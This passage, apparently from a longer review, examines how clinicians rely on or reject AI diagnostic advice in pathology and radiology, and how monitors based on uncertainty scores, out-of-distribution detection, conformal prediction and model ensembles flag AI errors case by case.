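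Anchoring occurs when an early piece of information pulls a later judgement towards it, even if the information is irrelevant. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 45 percent among people who saw the wheel stop at 65, and 25 percent among those who saw it stop at 10. An AI estimate can similarly pull a pathologist's judgement towards it, even if the pathologist does not accept it outright.

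Under-reliance, the opposite of automation bias, means ignoring or rejecting correct advice. Some researchers attribute it to "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to trust a program over one's own experience. A doctor who never listens to the AI avoids automation bias but doesn't benefit from the software, so a study that counts only one kind of mistake can be misleading.

### The weight of advice

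When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the advice moved someone:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20 percent of the cells in an image are tumour cells, then revises this to 30 percent after seeing the AI's estimate of 40 percent. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the pathologist ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means that they fully accepted its estimate. If the pathologist had moved away from the AI's estimate, to 15 percent, the weight would have been −0.25. The weight is undefined when the initial estimate equals the advice.

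Moving halfway towards the AI's estimate, a weight of 0.5, can be sensible. If the pathologist and the AI are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, the average of their estimates will usually be better than either alone. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), people typically move only about 30 percent of the way towards someone else's advice, while British general practitioners in an earlier study of cancer risk gave an algorithm's advice a weight of about 0.54. We can't tell from either figure whether the advice deserved that much weight.

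### Tumour-cell estimates by 28 pathology experts

Rosbach and colleagues ran what they believe is the first systematic study of automation bias and anchoring in pathology. They recruited 25 pathologists, 2 pathology residents and 1 non-physician who works with pathology samples. More than half had over 15 years of experience. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches of breast and bowel tissue.

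Pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a sample before some genetic tests, because these tests can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. Direct DNA sequencing, for example, needs about 25 percent tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage and sends an unsuitable sample, a false negative result could lead to the wrong treatment.

Participants first estimated all 20 patches by themselves. At least two weeks later, they saw the same patches again, this time with an AI estimate. In each round, half the patches came with a ten-second countdown. The average distance from the correct answer, in percentage points, was:

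| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | 15.3 | 12.2 |

Estimates were therefore more accurate in the AI round. But in 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, participants crossed the 25 percent line to agree with the AI, and 29 of these switches were correct. In the other 38, participants moved from the correct side to the wrong one. These wrong switches make up 7 percent of all AI-assisted estimates, within the range of 6 to 11 percent that an earlier review found in other medical fields.

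The AI's errors came from a real program, which the researchers trained on one public collection of breast cancer images and then used on patches from that collection and two others. It was very accurate on about half of the patches and made considerable errors on the rest, much as a product might when a hospital's slides differ from its training images. But the researchers chose the patches and balanced the two sets so that each had a similar mix of overestimates and underestimates, so the 7 percent rate can't be applied to a commercial product. A more accurate AI would have given participants fewer wrong estimates to follow, though they might also have trusted it more.

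### Better estimates and wrong switches

Accuracy can improve while wrong switches outnumber right ones because the two results measure different things. Suppose a pathologist estimates two samples and moves halfway towards the AI each time:

| | Correct answer | First estimate | AI | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample A | 60% | 40% | 56% | 48% |
| Sample B | 20% | 22% | 34% | 28% |

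The average error falls from 11 points to 10, thanks to a large improvement on sample A. But sample A was always suitable for sequencing, so the improvement makes no difference to the patient. The AI has changed only the decision about sample B, which is now sent for sequencing even though it is unsuitable.

Most of the real wrong switches were worse than this example. The final estimates in those 38 cases were off by an average of 24 points. The other 522 estimates were off by about 11, and there were enough of them to make the overall result look good. For a patient whose treatment depends on the genetic test, which side of the 25 percent line the estimate falls on matters more than the average error. But the difference between 38 wrong switches and 29 right ones could be chance, so the study does not show that the AI made decisions at the line worse overall.

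A more serious weakness is that everyone did the task first without AI and then with it, and nobody repeated it without AI. Pathologists do not always give the same answer twice, especially near a threshold, so some of the 67 switches might have happened without AI. Some of the gain in accuracy might also have come from practice.

The same problem affects the measurement of anchoring. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the participant's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, but only 0.30 when it was further away. This suggests that participants could often tell good advice from bad, but could not ignore the bad advice entirely. However, people who make a poor first estimate tend to do better on a second try even without help, and if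 the AI is accurate, this improvement will look like following its advice.

Time pressure seemed to make participants rely more on the AI. The weight they gave its advice rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it. There were 19 wrong switches in each condition. Those made under the countdown were 28 points from the truth, compared with 19 points without it, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance. A countdown is also a poor imitation of a busy day, because a pathologist on a busy day can spend longer on one slide by hurrying through others.

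Participants with more experience relied less on the AI. In an earlier report on the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) concluded that pathologists were mostly unwilling to accept advice, correct or not, that contradicted their first judgement.

### Correct advice that doctors ignored

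Dermatologists were even harder to persuade. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. After rating each lesion, the dermatologists saw an AI rating and could change their own. The researchers made the AI wrong on 5 randomly chosen lesions and told participants that it was about 80 percent accurate.

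The dermatologists' accuracy rose only from about 64 to 65 percent, although the AI was right 79 percent of the time. They corrected their answer in 139 of the 1,384 cases (10 percent) where they were wrong and the AI was right, and kept it in 487 of the 569 cases (86 percent) where they were right and the AI was wrong. The scoring was strict. Any rating near the middle of the scale counted as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved a malignant lesion from 35 to 58 out of 100 after seeing the AI's rating was still marked wrong. But participants moved on average only about a tenth of the way toward the AI's rating (a weight of advice of about 0.1), and most hardly changed their ratings.

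The program's advice had only a small influence on the dermatologists, but it was still risky. Correct advice raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while wrong advice lowered it by about 7. If they had reacted the same way to a worse program, they would have been more accurate without it once its accuracy fell below roughly 70 percent.

Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, found more willingness to take AI advice among 22 endoscopists who looked for early cancer in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. The endoscopists were right in 69 percent of 1,034 decisions without AI and 74 percent with it. The AI alone was right in 85 percent. When asked afterwards why they had rejected its advice, they often could not give a specific reason and said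 that it "did not feel right".

The three studies look rather different when the rates are based only on cases in which the doctor could have made the mistake:

| | Tumour-cell estimates | Skin lesions | Barrett's oesophagus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice after being right, share of all decisions | 7% | 1.5% | 2% |
| Followed wrong advice, share of cases where the doctor was right and the AI wrong | Not reported | 14% | 29% |
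| Accepted correct advice, share of cases where the doctor was wrong and the AI right | Not reported | 10% | 36% |

In Barrett's oesophagus, wrong AI advice changed a correct diagnosis in 2 percent of cases overall, but in 20 of the 70 cases where it could have done so. A low overall rate may only mean that the AI was seldom wrong. If an upgrade made the AI more accurate, automation bias could therefore look rarer even if doctors had become less critical of its advice.

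Endoscopists changed their diagnosis 122 times, 91 times for the better and 31 times for the worse. In 11 of those 31 cases, they abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI supported. Automation bias cannot explain these 11 changes, which may reflect distrust of the AI or uncertainty on viewing a difficult video again. An experiment like the one on tumour cells therefore needs a group that reads everything twice without AI.

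Always following the AI would have made about 11 percent more decisions correct, a large improvement. The endoscopists would have gained the 165 cases in which they disregarded correct advice but lost the 55 in which they were right and the AI was wrong, a net gain of 110. Roser and colleagues suggest a gain of about 16 percent, but they count only the 165 gained cases. But always following the AI would make the doctor useless as a check on the software. The balance could also be different among ordinary patients, because more than half of the videos showed cancer or precancerous changes.

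AI also made the endoscopists more confident. On a scale from 0 to 9, their average confidence rose from 3.4 to 4.2 when they changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one, and from 2.8 to 3.8 when they changed a right one to a wrong one. The second increase could be due to chance because there were only 31 such changes. But if it is real, a doctor's growing confidence after seeing the AI output is weak evidence that the diagnosis is now correct.

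### When doctors follow wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists often followed wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories with the help of a supposed AI. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

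The difference is probably due in part to when the clinicians saw the AI's answer. The dermatologists had to commit to their own answer first, and people may not like to contradict themselves. The radiologists could look at the AI's suggestion while forming their opinion, as in a concurrent read. They had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. A pathologist who has used a good program for months will have seen hundreds, so the mammogram experiment is worrying even though its 30 percent error rate was unrealistically high.

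The throat biopsy study in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* is closer to ordinary practice. Eight pathologists examined 115 slides with and without AI, in random order. They recognised 89 percent of the invasive cancers with AI and 83 percent without it, but some of them missed cancers with AI that they had found without it.

The software had shown the pathologists low confidence scores for all the wrong predictions behind these misses. Less experienced pathologists still accepted predictions of normal tissue or mild abnormality. Two specialists also missed cancers but chose high-grade dysplasia, a severe precancerous change, which would probably have led to closer follow-up. Showing a warning therefore does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. The researchers suggest making low scores more prominent, for example with a pop-up, but did not test this.

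In 15 other readings, the same pathologists made the opposite mistake, diagnosing high-grade dysplasia when the software correctly identified cancer, usually with high confidence. Training that only told them to be more sceptical of AI might have prevented some of the misses but caused more of these errors.

None of these experiments involved prostate biopsies. Saraf and colleagues compared their prostate software with pathologists working without it, so their study could not show how pathologists would respond to the software's mistakes.

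### Telling physicians who is responsible

If doctors do not check AI advice enough, a hospital might try to make them more careful by stating who will be held responsible for mistakes. But sharing responsibility could make them less careful, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested how assigned responsibility affects AI-assisted diagnosis by physicians in China. They randomly assigned 105 physicians to four groups and excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 24 in each group. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination. After giving a diagnosis, the physician saw advice and reasoning from ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, and could revise the diagnosis if the advice disagreed with it.

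The control group had no special rule about responsibility. In the full responsibility group, physicians bore all the responsibility, and in the equal responsibility group, they shared it with the AI's developers. In the "dynamic" group, a reminder of accountability appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. The results were:

| Group | Share of final diagnoses correct | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) |
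|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.592 | – |
| Full responsibility | 0.596 | 0.004 (−0.089 to 0.098) |
| Equal responsibility | 0.496 | −0.096 (−0.199 to 0.007) |
| Reminder at disagreement | 0.717 | 0.125 (0.043 to 0.207) |

The group with the reminder got about 7 out of 10 cases right, compared with 6 in the control group. The groups' initial diagnoses did not differ significantly, so the improvement came after the physicians saw the AI's advice. The apparent harm from equal responsibility could be due to chance.

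Full responsibility made no detectable difference. Liu and Wu take this as a sign that liability pressure may not be enough to overcome cognitive biases. But physicians normally expect to answer for their diagnoses, so the control group may have felt fully responsible already. Participants also couldn't be sued and had no patients to worry about. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a hospital or court changed the rules.

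### Why the reminder might have worked

The reminder's benefit is unlikely to be pure chance, but the study was too small to estimate its size precisely. Every physician saw the same ten cases, so the effect could depend heavily on two or three of them. Written exam cases already contain the relevant facts in words, whereas a pathologist has to find them in an image.

It is also unclear whether responsibility contributed to this result. The reminder came when a second look was most useful, and a neutral message such as "You and the AI disagree. Please check the case again" might have worked just as well. The full and equal responsibility groups also saw prompts before their final diagnosis, but these repeated different rules. To isolate the effect of responsibility, the researchers would have needed another group that saw a neutral message at the same point.

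Liu and Wu suggest that the reminder encouraged physicians to verify the AI's advice, but it may instead have encouraged them to accept it. Physicians who got the reminder changed their diagnoses more often than the control group did, and a recent language model may answer licensing exam questions very accurately. If the AI was nearly always right, the main problem was that physicians relied on it too little, and the reminder helped by making them reconsider their own answers.

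That explanation does not fit the equal responsibility group, which also changed its diagnoses more often than the control group but ended up with the lowest accuracy. Liu and Wu do not report how often the AI was right, so we cannot tell whether these physicians followed bad advice or happened to give worse first answers. The researchers also did not measure how responsible the physicians felt, and they acknowledge that diffusion of responsibility is only a possible explanation.

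Their second main result concerns calibration, or how well physicians' confidence matched their accuracy. They define it as the absolute difference between confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and correctness, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The control group's value was 0.150, and lower is better. But a physician who is 70 percent confident about every case has a gap of 0.3 on each right answer and 0.7 on each wrong one. At the control group's accuracy, the average gap would be:

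(0.592 × 0.3) + (0.408 × 0.7) ≈ 0.46

A value of 0.150 would require physicians to be almost certain of their right answers and have almost no confidence in their wrong ones. The reminder group's value of 0.040 is even less plausible. The figures make more sense as overconfidence, meaning average confidence minus average accuracy. If so, average confidence was about 0.74 in the control group, 0.76 in the reminder group and 0.88 in the equal responsibility group. The reminder would then have improved calibration by making physicians more accurate, without making them much more cautious. Sharing responsibility would have been associated with higher confidence but no greater accuracy, which would be dangerous if other studies confirm it.

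The experiment gives hospitals a reason to test reminders that appear when the pathologist and the software disagree. But pathologists in a busy laboratory might soon dismiss the reminders without reading them, a risk that Liu and Wu also mention. The reminders also would not appear when the pathologist and the software make the same mistake.

The study is a poor argument against sharing liability, because a hospital can agree with a developer to share the cost of compensation and still tell the pathologist to examine every slide as though nobody else will. The possible harm comes from giving the pathologist the impression that part of the examination is someone else's job.

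### Warning people that AI makes mistakes

Warning people is easier than changing the rules, but the effects of warnings are inconsistent. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments with students and online volunteers. Participants imagined they were doctors and classified invented tissue images by whether most cells were dark or light. The AI was wrong on 10 of 60 images, always on images with the same mixture of cells. Participants then classified 25 more images without AI.

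In the first experiment, some participants read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong and others that 80 percent were correct. In the other two, the warning said only that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of image on which the AI was wrong:

| Experiment and group | AI on | AI off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
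| 1: told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: told nothing | 29% | 19% |
| 2: warned | 17% | 14% |
| 2: not warned | 30% | 28% |
| 3: warned | 32% | 15% |
| 3: not warned | 35% | 24% |
| 3: warned, never had AI | 4% | 6% |

The warnings helped in the first two experiments, although the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups could be due to chance. In the third, people with AI help made many more errors than those without it, whether or not they had read the warning. A general warning in a training course or user manual is therefore unlikely to be enough.

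Many participants kept making the AI's mistake after the AI was switched off. The third experiment does not establish that the warning reduced this lasting effect, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. Vicente and Matute conclude that it did, because only the unwarned group still differed significantly from people who had never had AI, but testing the warning's effect requires comparing the two groups directly.

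If pathologists pick up habits from software in the same way, a second read would be less independent than it looks. Months of using the program, or knowing that an AI check will follow, could shape the pathologist's first opinion. Experienced pathologists should be more resistant than volunteers who have just learned to compare dark and light cells. But the volunteers' task was so easy that those without AI rarely made the mistake, and the AI still misled many of those who had it.

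### Learning from patients' outcomes

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors eventually learn to distrust a faulty program by seeing what happens to their patients. They ran two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians. An AI labelled 60 fictitious patients as highly or less sensitive to a new drug. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, since the drug worked equally well in both groups.

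In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. Physicians gave it to 89 percent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56 percent of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct answer was 50 for both.

In the second experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with or without the drug, yet physicians rated its effectiveness at 68 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 47 for the rest.

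Part of the problem was how the physicians used the drug. In the first experiment, they gave it to so many of the 30 patients the AI had labelled sensitive that they saw only about three go untreated, far too few to learn how such patients did without it. Because they acted on the AI's labels, they didn't get the evidence that could have exposed the mistake.

Vinas and colleagues accept that trusting the labels may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the invented disease, and doctors usually have good reason to follow an established classification. No group received labels from another source, so the experiments do not show that AI labels are more persuasive than those from a colleague or a guideline. An earlier study by the same researchers found a similar effect in members of the public.

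Pathologists usually have much less chance to learn than these physicians did, since they may never hear of a cancer they missed. They are more likely to order an extra stain or ask a colleague's opinion when they disagree with the software, so they will learn more about those cases than about the ones where they agreed. A laboratory could correct this by sending a random sample of the agreed cases for a second review and telling the original pathologists the results.

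## How each AI output can be checked as it is produced

Pathologists miss some of the software's mistakes, and a per-case monitor is meant to warn them before sign-out. The correct diagnosis has not yet been established, so the monitor has to rely on indirect signs of possible error, such as a poor image, unfamiliar tissue, an answer that changes when the network changes slightly, or disagreement with other software.

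Hospitals can use only some of these signs because commercial products are usually closed. The hospital sends an image and receives a rating, but cannot see the network's weights, its training images or, in many cases, the score behind the rating. A developer can build any of the following methods into its own product, but a hospital or a company that sells monitors needs one that works without access to the product's internals.

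### Poor images and unfamiliar tissue

A check on image quality, like the one Aperio iQC DX makes, needs only the image, so it works with any product. But a sharp image can still show tissue that the software was not built for. A program that can answer only "cancer" or "benign" will give one of those answers for a slide from the wrong organ.

Out-of-distribution detection is the search for images unlike those the AI was trained on. Typically, a network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar lists. A monitor measures how far the new image's embedding lies from those of the training images and issues an alert if the distance is too great.

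Another approach uses the diagnostic software's own hesitation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, included it in TRUECAM, a set of checks that developers can add to pathology software. The software in their main test distinguishes two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. It divides each slide into small tiles and gives each tile a probability for each type. The monitor takes the higher probability for each tile and averages these over the tiles:

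unfamiliarity score = 1 − average of the highest probabilities

If three tiles have highest probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.2. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5, the score is 0.45, which is more suspicious.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with 218 slides of non-cancerous lung tissue, for which both of the software's possible answers are wrong. At a threshold that caught 98 percent of these slides, the monitor also rejected 13.1 percent of the cancer slides. The monitor did better with software based on foundation models, which are large networks that developers train on many kinds of slides and then adapt to particular tasks.

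This score requires the probability for every tile, which a closed product may not provide. A research group at Stanford University avoids the problem by making embeddings with its own network. Carey's *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures* describes the group's monitor for a commercial program that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. The monitor compares each new scan with earlier scans on which the program had correctly found no bleed. If the program finds no bleed but the scan looks unlike the earlier ones, the program may have missed a bleed.

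The program alone found 64 percent of the 567 bleeds in the test and missed 206. Adding the monitor raised the share found to 75 or 81 percent, depending on the threshold, so the monitor caught roughly 64 or 98 of the missed bleeds. Carey reports "moderate rises in false positives" but gives no numbers, so it is hard to judge whether the alerts would be worth answering.

An image's similarity to the training data is not a reliable guide to whether the AI has read it correctly. For example, a prostate core with a tiny cancer at one end looks almost exactly like the thousands of benign cores in the training set, so the AI could miss the cancer.

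### Repeated and distance-aware predictions

A network can assign a diagnosis a 99 percent probability and still be wrong, especially on tissue unlike its training images. One way to test such a prediction is to change the network slightly and see whether the answer changes.

Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, did this with software for the same two lung cancers. They analysed each tile 30 times, each time switching off a random selection of the network's nodes, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. The average of the 30 results is the prediction, and their standard deviation measures the uncertainty. Here are two invented tiles with five runs each:

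| | Probability of squamous cell carcinoma in each run | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tile A | 0.91, 0.93, 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Tile B | 0.95, 0.40, 0.85, 0.30, 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

Both averages favour squamous cell carcinoma, but the result for tile B depends heavily on which nodes are switched off. The software discards uncertain tiles and averages the uncertainty of the rest to decide whether the whole slide is uncertain. Dolezal and colleagues set the thresholds using only the training data. Some earlier researchers had set them after seeing the uncertainty scores of the test slides, which makes a monitor appear to work better than it would in a new hospital.

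On slides from a separate collection, the ordinary software was right for 85.3 percent of patients. The version with dropout was right for 97.5 percent of patients with confident predictions. The second figure excludes patients without confident predictions, who still need a diagnosis.

The researchers also gave the software 4,015 tumours that were neither adenocarcinoma nor squamous cell carcinoma. It marked 78.5 percent of them as uncertain, but gave the other 862 a wrong diagnosis with high confidence.

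One cause of such failures is that a network can give very different images nearly the same embedding, so that an unfamiliar tumour ends up among familiar ones. TRUECAM tries to prevent this with a technique called a spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process. During training, it limits how far the network can stretch or shrink the differences between images. For two images *x*₁ and *x*₂ with embeddings *h*(*x*₁) and *h*(*x*₂), the distance between the embeddings has to stay within fixed limits:

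*L*₁ × distance(*x*₁, *x*₂) ≤ distance(*h*(*x*₁), *h*(*x*₂)) ≤ *L*₂ × distance(*x*₁, *x*₂)

*L*₁ is a positive number below 1, and *L*₂ is above 1. The network's last layer is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain as a new image gets further from the training examples. It calculates the similarity of two images as exp(−*d*²/2), where *d* is the distance between their embeddings. The similarity is 1 at distance 0, about 0.61 at distance 1 and about 0.01 at distance 3.

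The software needs to analyse each tile only once, and in the tests by Zhang and colleagues it was five times as fast as a version with dropout. It also classified 87.5 percent of patients correctly, compared with 84.3 percent for the original software.

Dropout requires control of the network and the distance-aware method requires retraining it, so hospitals cannot add either to a closed product and depend on the developer to supply an uncertainty score. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026) tested a Siemens Healthineers prototype for head CT that has such a score built in. The score runs from 50 to 100 percent and combines the prediction's distance from the decision threshold with a measure of the network's internal uncertainty.

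The prototype missed 20 of 314 bleeds in 2,960 scans. Treating every scan with a confidence score below 60 percent as suspicious would have sent 73 more scans to a radiologist. The paper's figures for how many more bleeds this would have caught are inconsistent, but they imply between three and seven. At least 13 of the missed bleeds therefore had confidence scores of 60 percent or higher. Tombach and colleagues chose the 60 percent cut-off using the same scans they tested it on, so it may perform worse on other scans.

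### Conformal prediction

An uncertainty score does not show how often the software will be wrong above or below a given threshold. Conformal prediction uses cases with known diagnoses to set the threshold so that the software's answers include the correct one at a chosen rate. The software can give more than one answer for a case when uncertainty is high.

Suppose a laboratory has 19 prostate cores that it did not use to train the software, and pathologists have established whether each contains cancer. For each core, the laboratory calculates a nonconformity score:

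score = 1 − the probability that the software gave to the correct diagnosis

If a core contains cancer and the software gave cancer a probability of 0.9, the score is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. A high score means the software favoured the wrong diagnosis. The laboratory then sorts the 19 scores from lowest to highest. If it wants the answers to include the correct diagnosis 90 percent of the time, it uses the 18th score as its threshold, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If the last three scores are 0.58, 0.62 and 0.81, the threshold is 0.62.

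For a new core, the software tries each possible diagnosis and keeps those with a score of 0.62 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.38. The diagnoses it keeps are the prediction set:

| New core | Probability of cancer | Probability of benign | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | 0.07 | Cancer |
| B | 0.55 | 0.45 | Cancer, benign |
| C | 0.30 | 0.70 | Benign |

When the set contains both diagnoses, the software in effect abstains, giving no single answer and leaving the core to the pathologist. A target of 90 percent may be too low for cancer, since the software gives core C a 30 percent probability of cancer and still reports only "benign". With a target of 95 percent, the threshold would be the 19th score, 0.81. The software would then keep any diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.19, so it would abstain on core C too.

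The method works because, if the new core comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls in the first 18 places is 18/20, or 90 percent, and in that case the correct diagnosis is in the set. More generally, with *R* calibration cases and a tolerated error rate of α, the guarantee is:

1 − α ≤ probability that the set contains the correct diagnosis ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*R* + 1)

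This probability is called the coverage. The lower limit holds even for poor software, which has to abstain more often. The method does not need the network's weights or training images, but it needs a probability for each possible diagnosis. Galen Second Read gives no score for slides it rates as unlikely to contain cancer, so a hospital could not use conformal prediction to find the cancers the software misses. A buyer could ask for these scores in the contract.

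### From prostate biopsies to TRUECAM

*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) applied conformal prediction to prostate cancer diagnosis. The software alone made 14 mistakes on 794 biopsies. With conformal prediction and a target of 99.9 percent, it made one mistake but left 175 biopsies (22 percent) to a pathologist. The software alone must have been right about at least 161 of those 175, because it made only 14 mistakes in total.

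The method was less useful for grading. With a target of 80 percent, it gave a single correct grade for only 37 percent of the cancerous biopsies and several possible grades for 43 percent. This uncertainty may reflect the task itself, since experienced pathologists also disagree about grades.

TRUECAM combines conformal prediction with the distance-aware network and the check for unfamiliar slides. It also discards tiles that do not help distinguish the two lung cancers, such as those showing inflamed or dead tissue. Zhang and colleagues calibrated it on 100 patients and tested it on 89 others, then averaged the results over many random splits of the patients. With a target of 95 percent, TRUECAM abstained on about 15 patients, and the number of misclassified patients fell from 14 to fewer than 4.

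Abstention accounted for only part of this improvement. The distance-aware network had already reduced the number of misclassified patients to about 11, and discarding unhelpful tiles reduced it to about 9. Abstention must therefore have prevented about 5 more mistakes. The software would probably have correctly classified the other 10 patients on whom it abstained.

A higher target sharply reduces the number of patients who get a single answer. With a target of 99 percent, the distance-aware network gave a single correct answer for only about 37 of the 89 patients, an estimate based on the improvement that Zhang and colleagues report over the dropout version. Fewer than 2 percent of its single answers were wrong, but more than half of the patients got no single answer.

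No pathologists used TRUECAM in these tests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to study how pathologists would respond when it abstains and how this would affect patients.

### What the coverage guarantee leaves out

A 95 percent guarantee is an average over cases like those in the calibration set, not the chance that a particular patient's result is right. Results can be much less reliable for some kinds of patient than for others. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have a common type of cancer and 100 have a rare one. If the prediction set is right for 882 of the first group (98 percent) and 68 of the second (68 percent), overall coverage is still 95 percent. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns about this.

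Laboratories can calibrate each group separately. According to *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026), an earlier study of skin images maintained coverage across demographic groups this way. But each group needs enough calibration cases, and a laboratory may see only a few examples of a rare cancer each year.

The 95 percent guarantee is an average that also includes the cases on which the software abstains. When it abstains, it outputs both "cancer" and "benign", a set that always includes the correct diagnosis, so all the mistakes occur among the single answers. If the software abstains on half of the patients and gives a wrong answer for 5 percent of all patients, one in ten of its single answers is wrong, even though the guarantee still holds.

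When the calibration set is small, coverage depends partly on which cases happen to be in it. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, calibrated software for nine types of colon tissue many times, using different cases each time. The target coverage was 90 percent. With 10 calibration cases, coverage fell below 85 percent in 19 percent of the calibrations. With 200 cases, it never fell below 85 percent.

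The 19 percent figure is about what one would expect. With 10 cases and a target of 90 percent, the threshold is the highest of the ten scores. Coverage falls below 85 percent if all ten scores come from the lowest 85 percent of possible scores, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20 percent. The guarantee averages over lucky and unlucky calibrations, but a hospital would probably calibrate once and use the result for months. With 100 calibration patients and a target of 95 percent, as in TRUECAM, a similar calculation shows that true coverage usually lies between 90 and 98 percent.

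The guarantee can fail if new cases differ from the calibration cases. When Olsson and colleagues used slides from a different scanner or laboratory, the error rate exceeded the tolerated rate. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of tabular data from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, reports coverage ranging from 12 to 100 percent against a target of 90 percent. In TRUECAM's test, which had a target of 95 percent, coverage fell to 47.7 percent when half of the slides showed non-cancerous lung and were not filtered out. Filtering raised coverage to 93.1 percent.

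A single odd result could come from a difficult slide or a changed scanner, but a series of them can show which. Olsson and colleagues needed 49 slides to detect the new scanner, and 10 and 12 to detect problems at two other laboratories. Some hospitals and radiology practices already use this kind of aggregate monitoring. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital system that continually recalculates fairness measures for each model across patient groups. If a model's measures cross a set limit, the hospital tests it again without showing doctors its results. In *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues studied a commercial head CT program on 332,809 past scans and tested whether a language model could automate the monitoring.

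### Agreement with independent models

A hospital can also use other software to do the same task and check whether the results match. This requires only the image and the product's final answer, so it suits closed products. But somebody has to build or buy the other software, and building it takes a large collection of images with known diagnoses for each task.

The most detailed test comes from radiology. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes the Ensembled Monitoring Model, developed at Stanford. It uses five neural networks of different designs, trained on 18,370 public head CT scans to recognise bleeding. Each network independently classifies a scan as "bleed" or "no bleed", and the monitor counts how many of the five results match that of the commercial product being checked.

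The researchers tested it with an FDA-cleared product on 2,919 scans, 1,315 of which showed a bleed. The results were:

| | Product right | Product wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 | 1,617 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 1,302 |
| Total | 2,327 | 592 | 2,919 |

The product was wrong on 592 scans, and at least one of the five networks disagreed with it on 454 of these (77 percent). On the other 138 (23 percent), all five agreed with the wrong answer. Fang and colleagues describe such cases as a small percentage, about 4 percent, but that is a percentage of all the scans. For a radiologist who wants to know how many of the product's mistakes the monitor would miss, the relevant figure is 23 percent.

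If every disagreement triggered an alert, 848 of the 1,302 alerts (65 percent) would be false alarms. Almost half of all scans would have an alert, so radiologists might soon ignore the alerts.

The product missed 532 bleeds, or 40 percent of the total, and wrongly reported a bleed on only 60 scans. The monitor therefore had many errors to detect. With a more accurate product, it would have fewer to detect, and a larger share of its alarms would be false.

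### Stricter alerts at different prevalences

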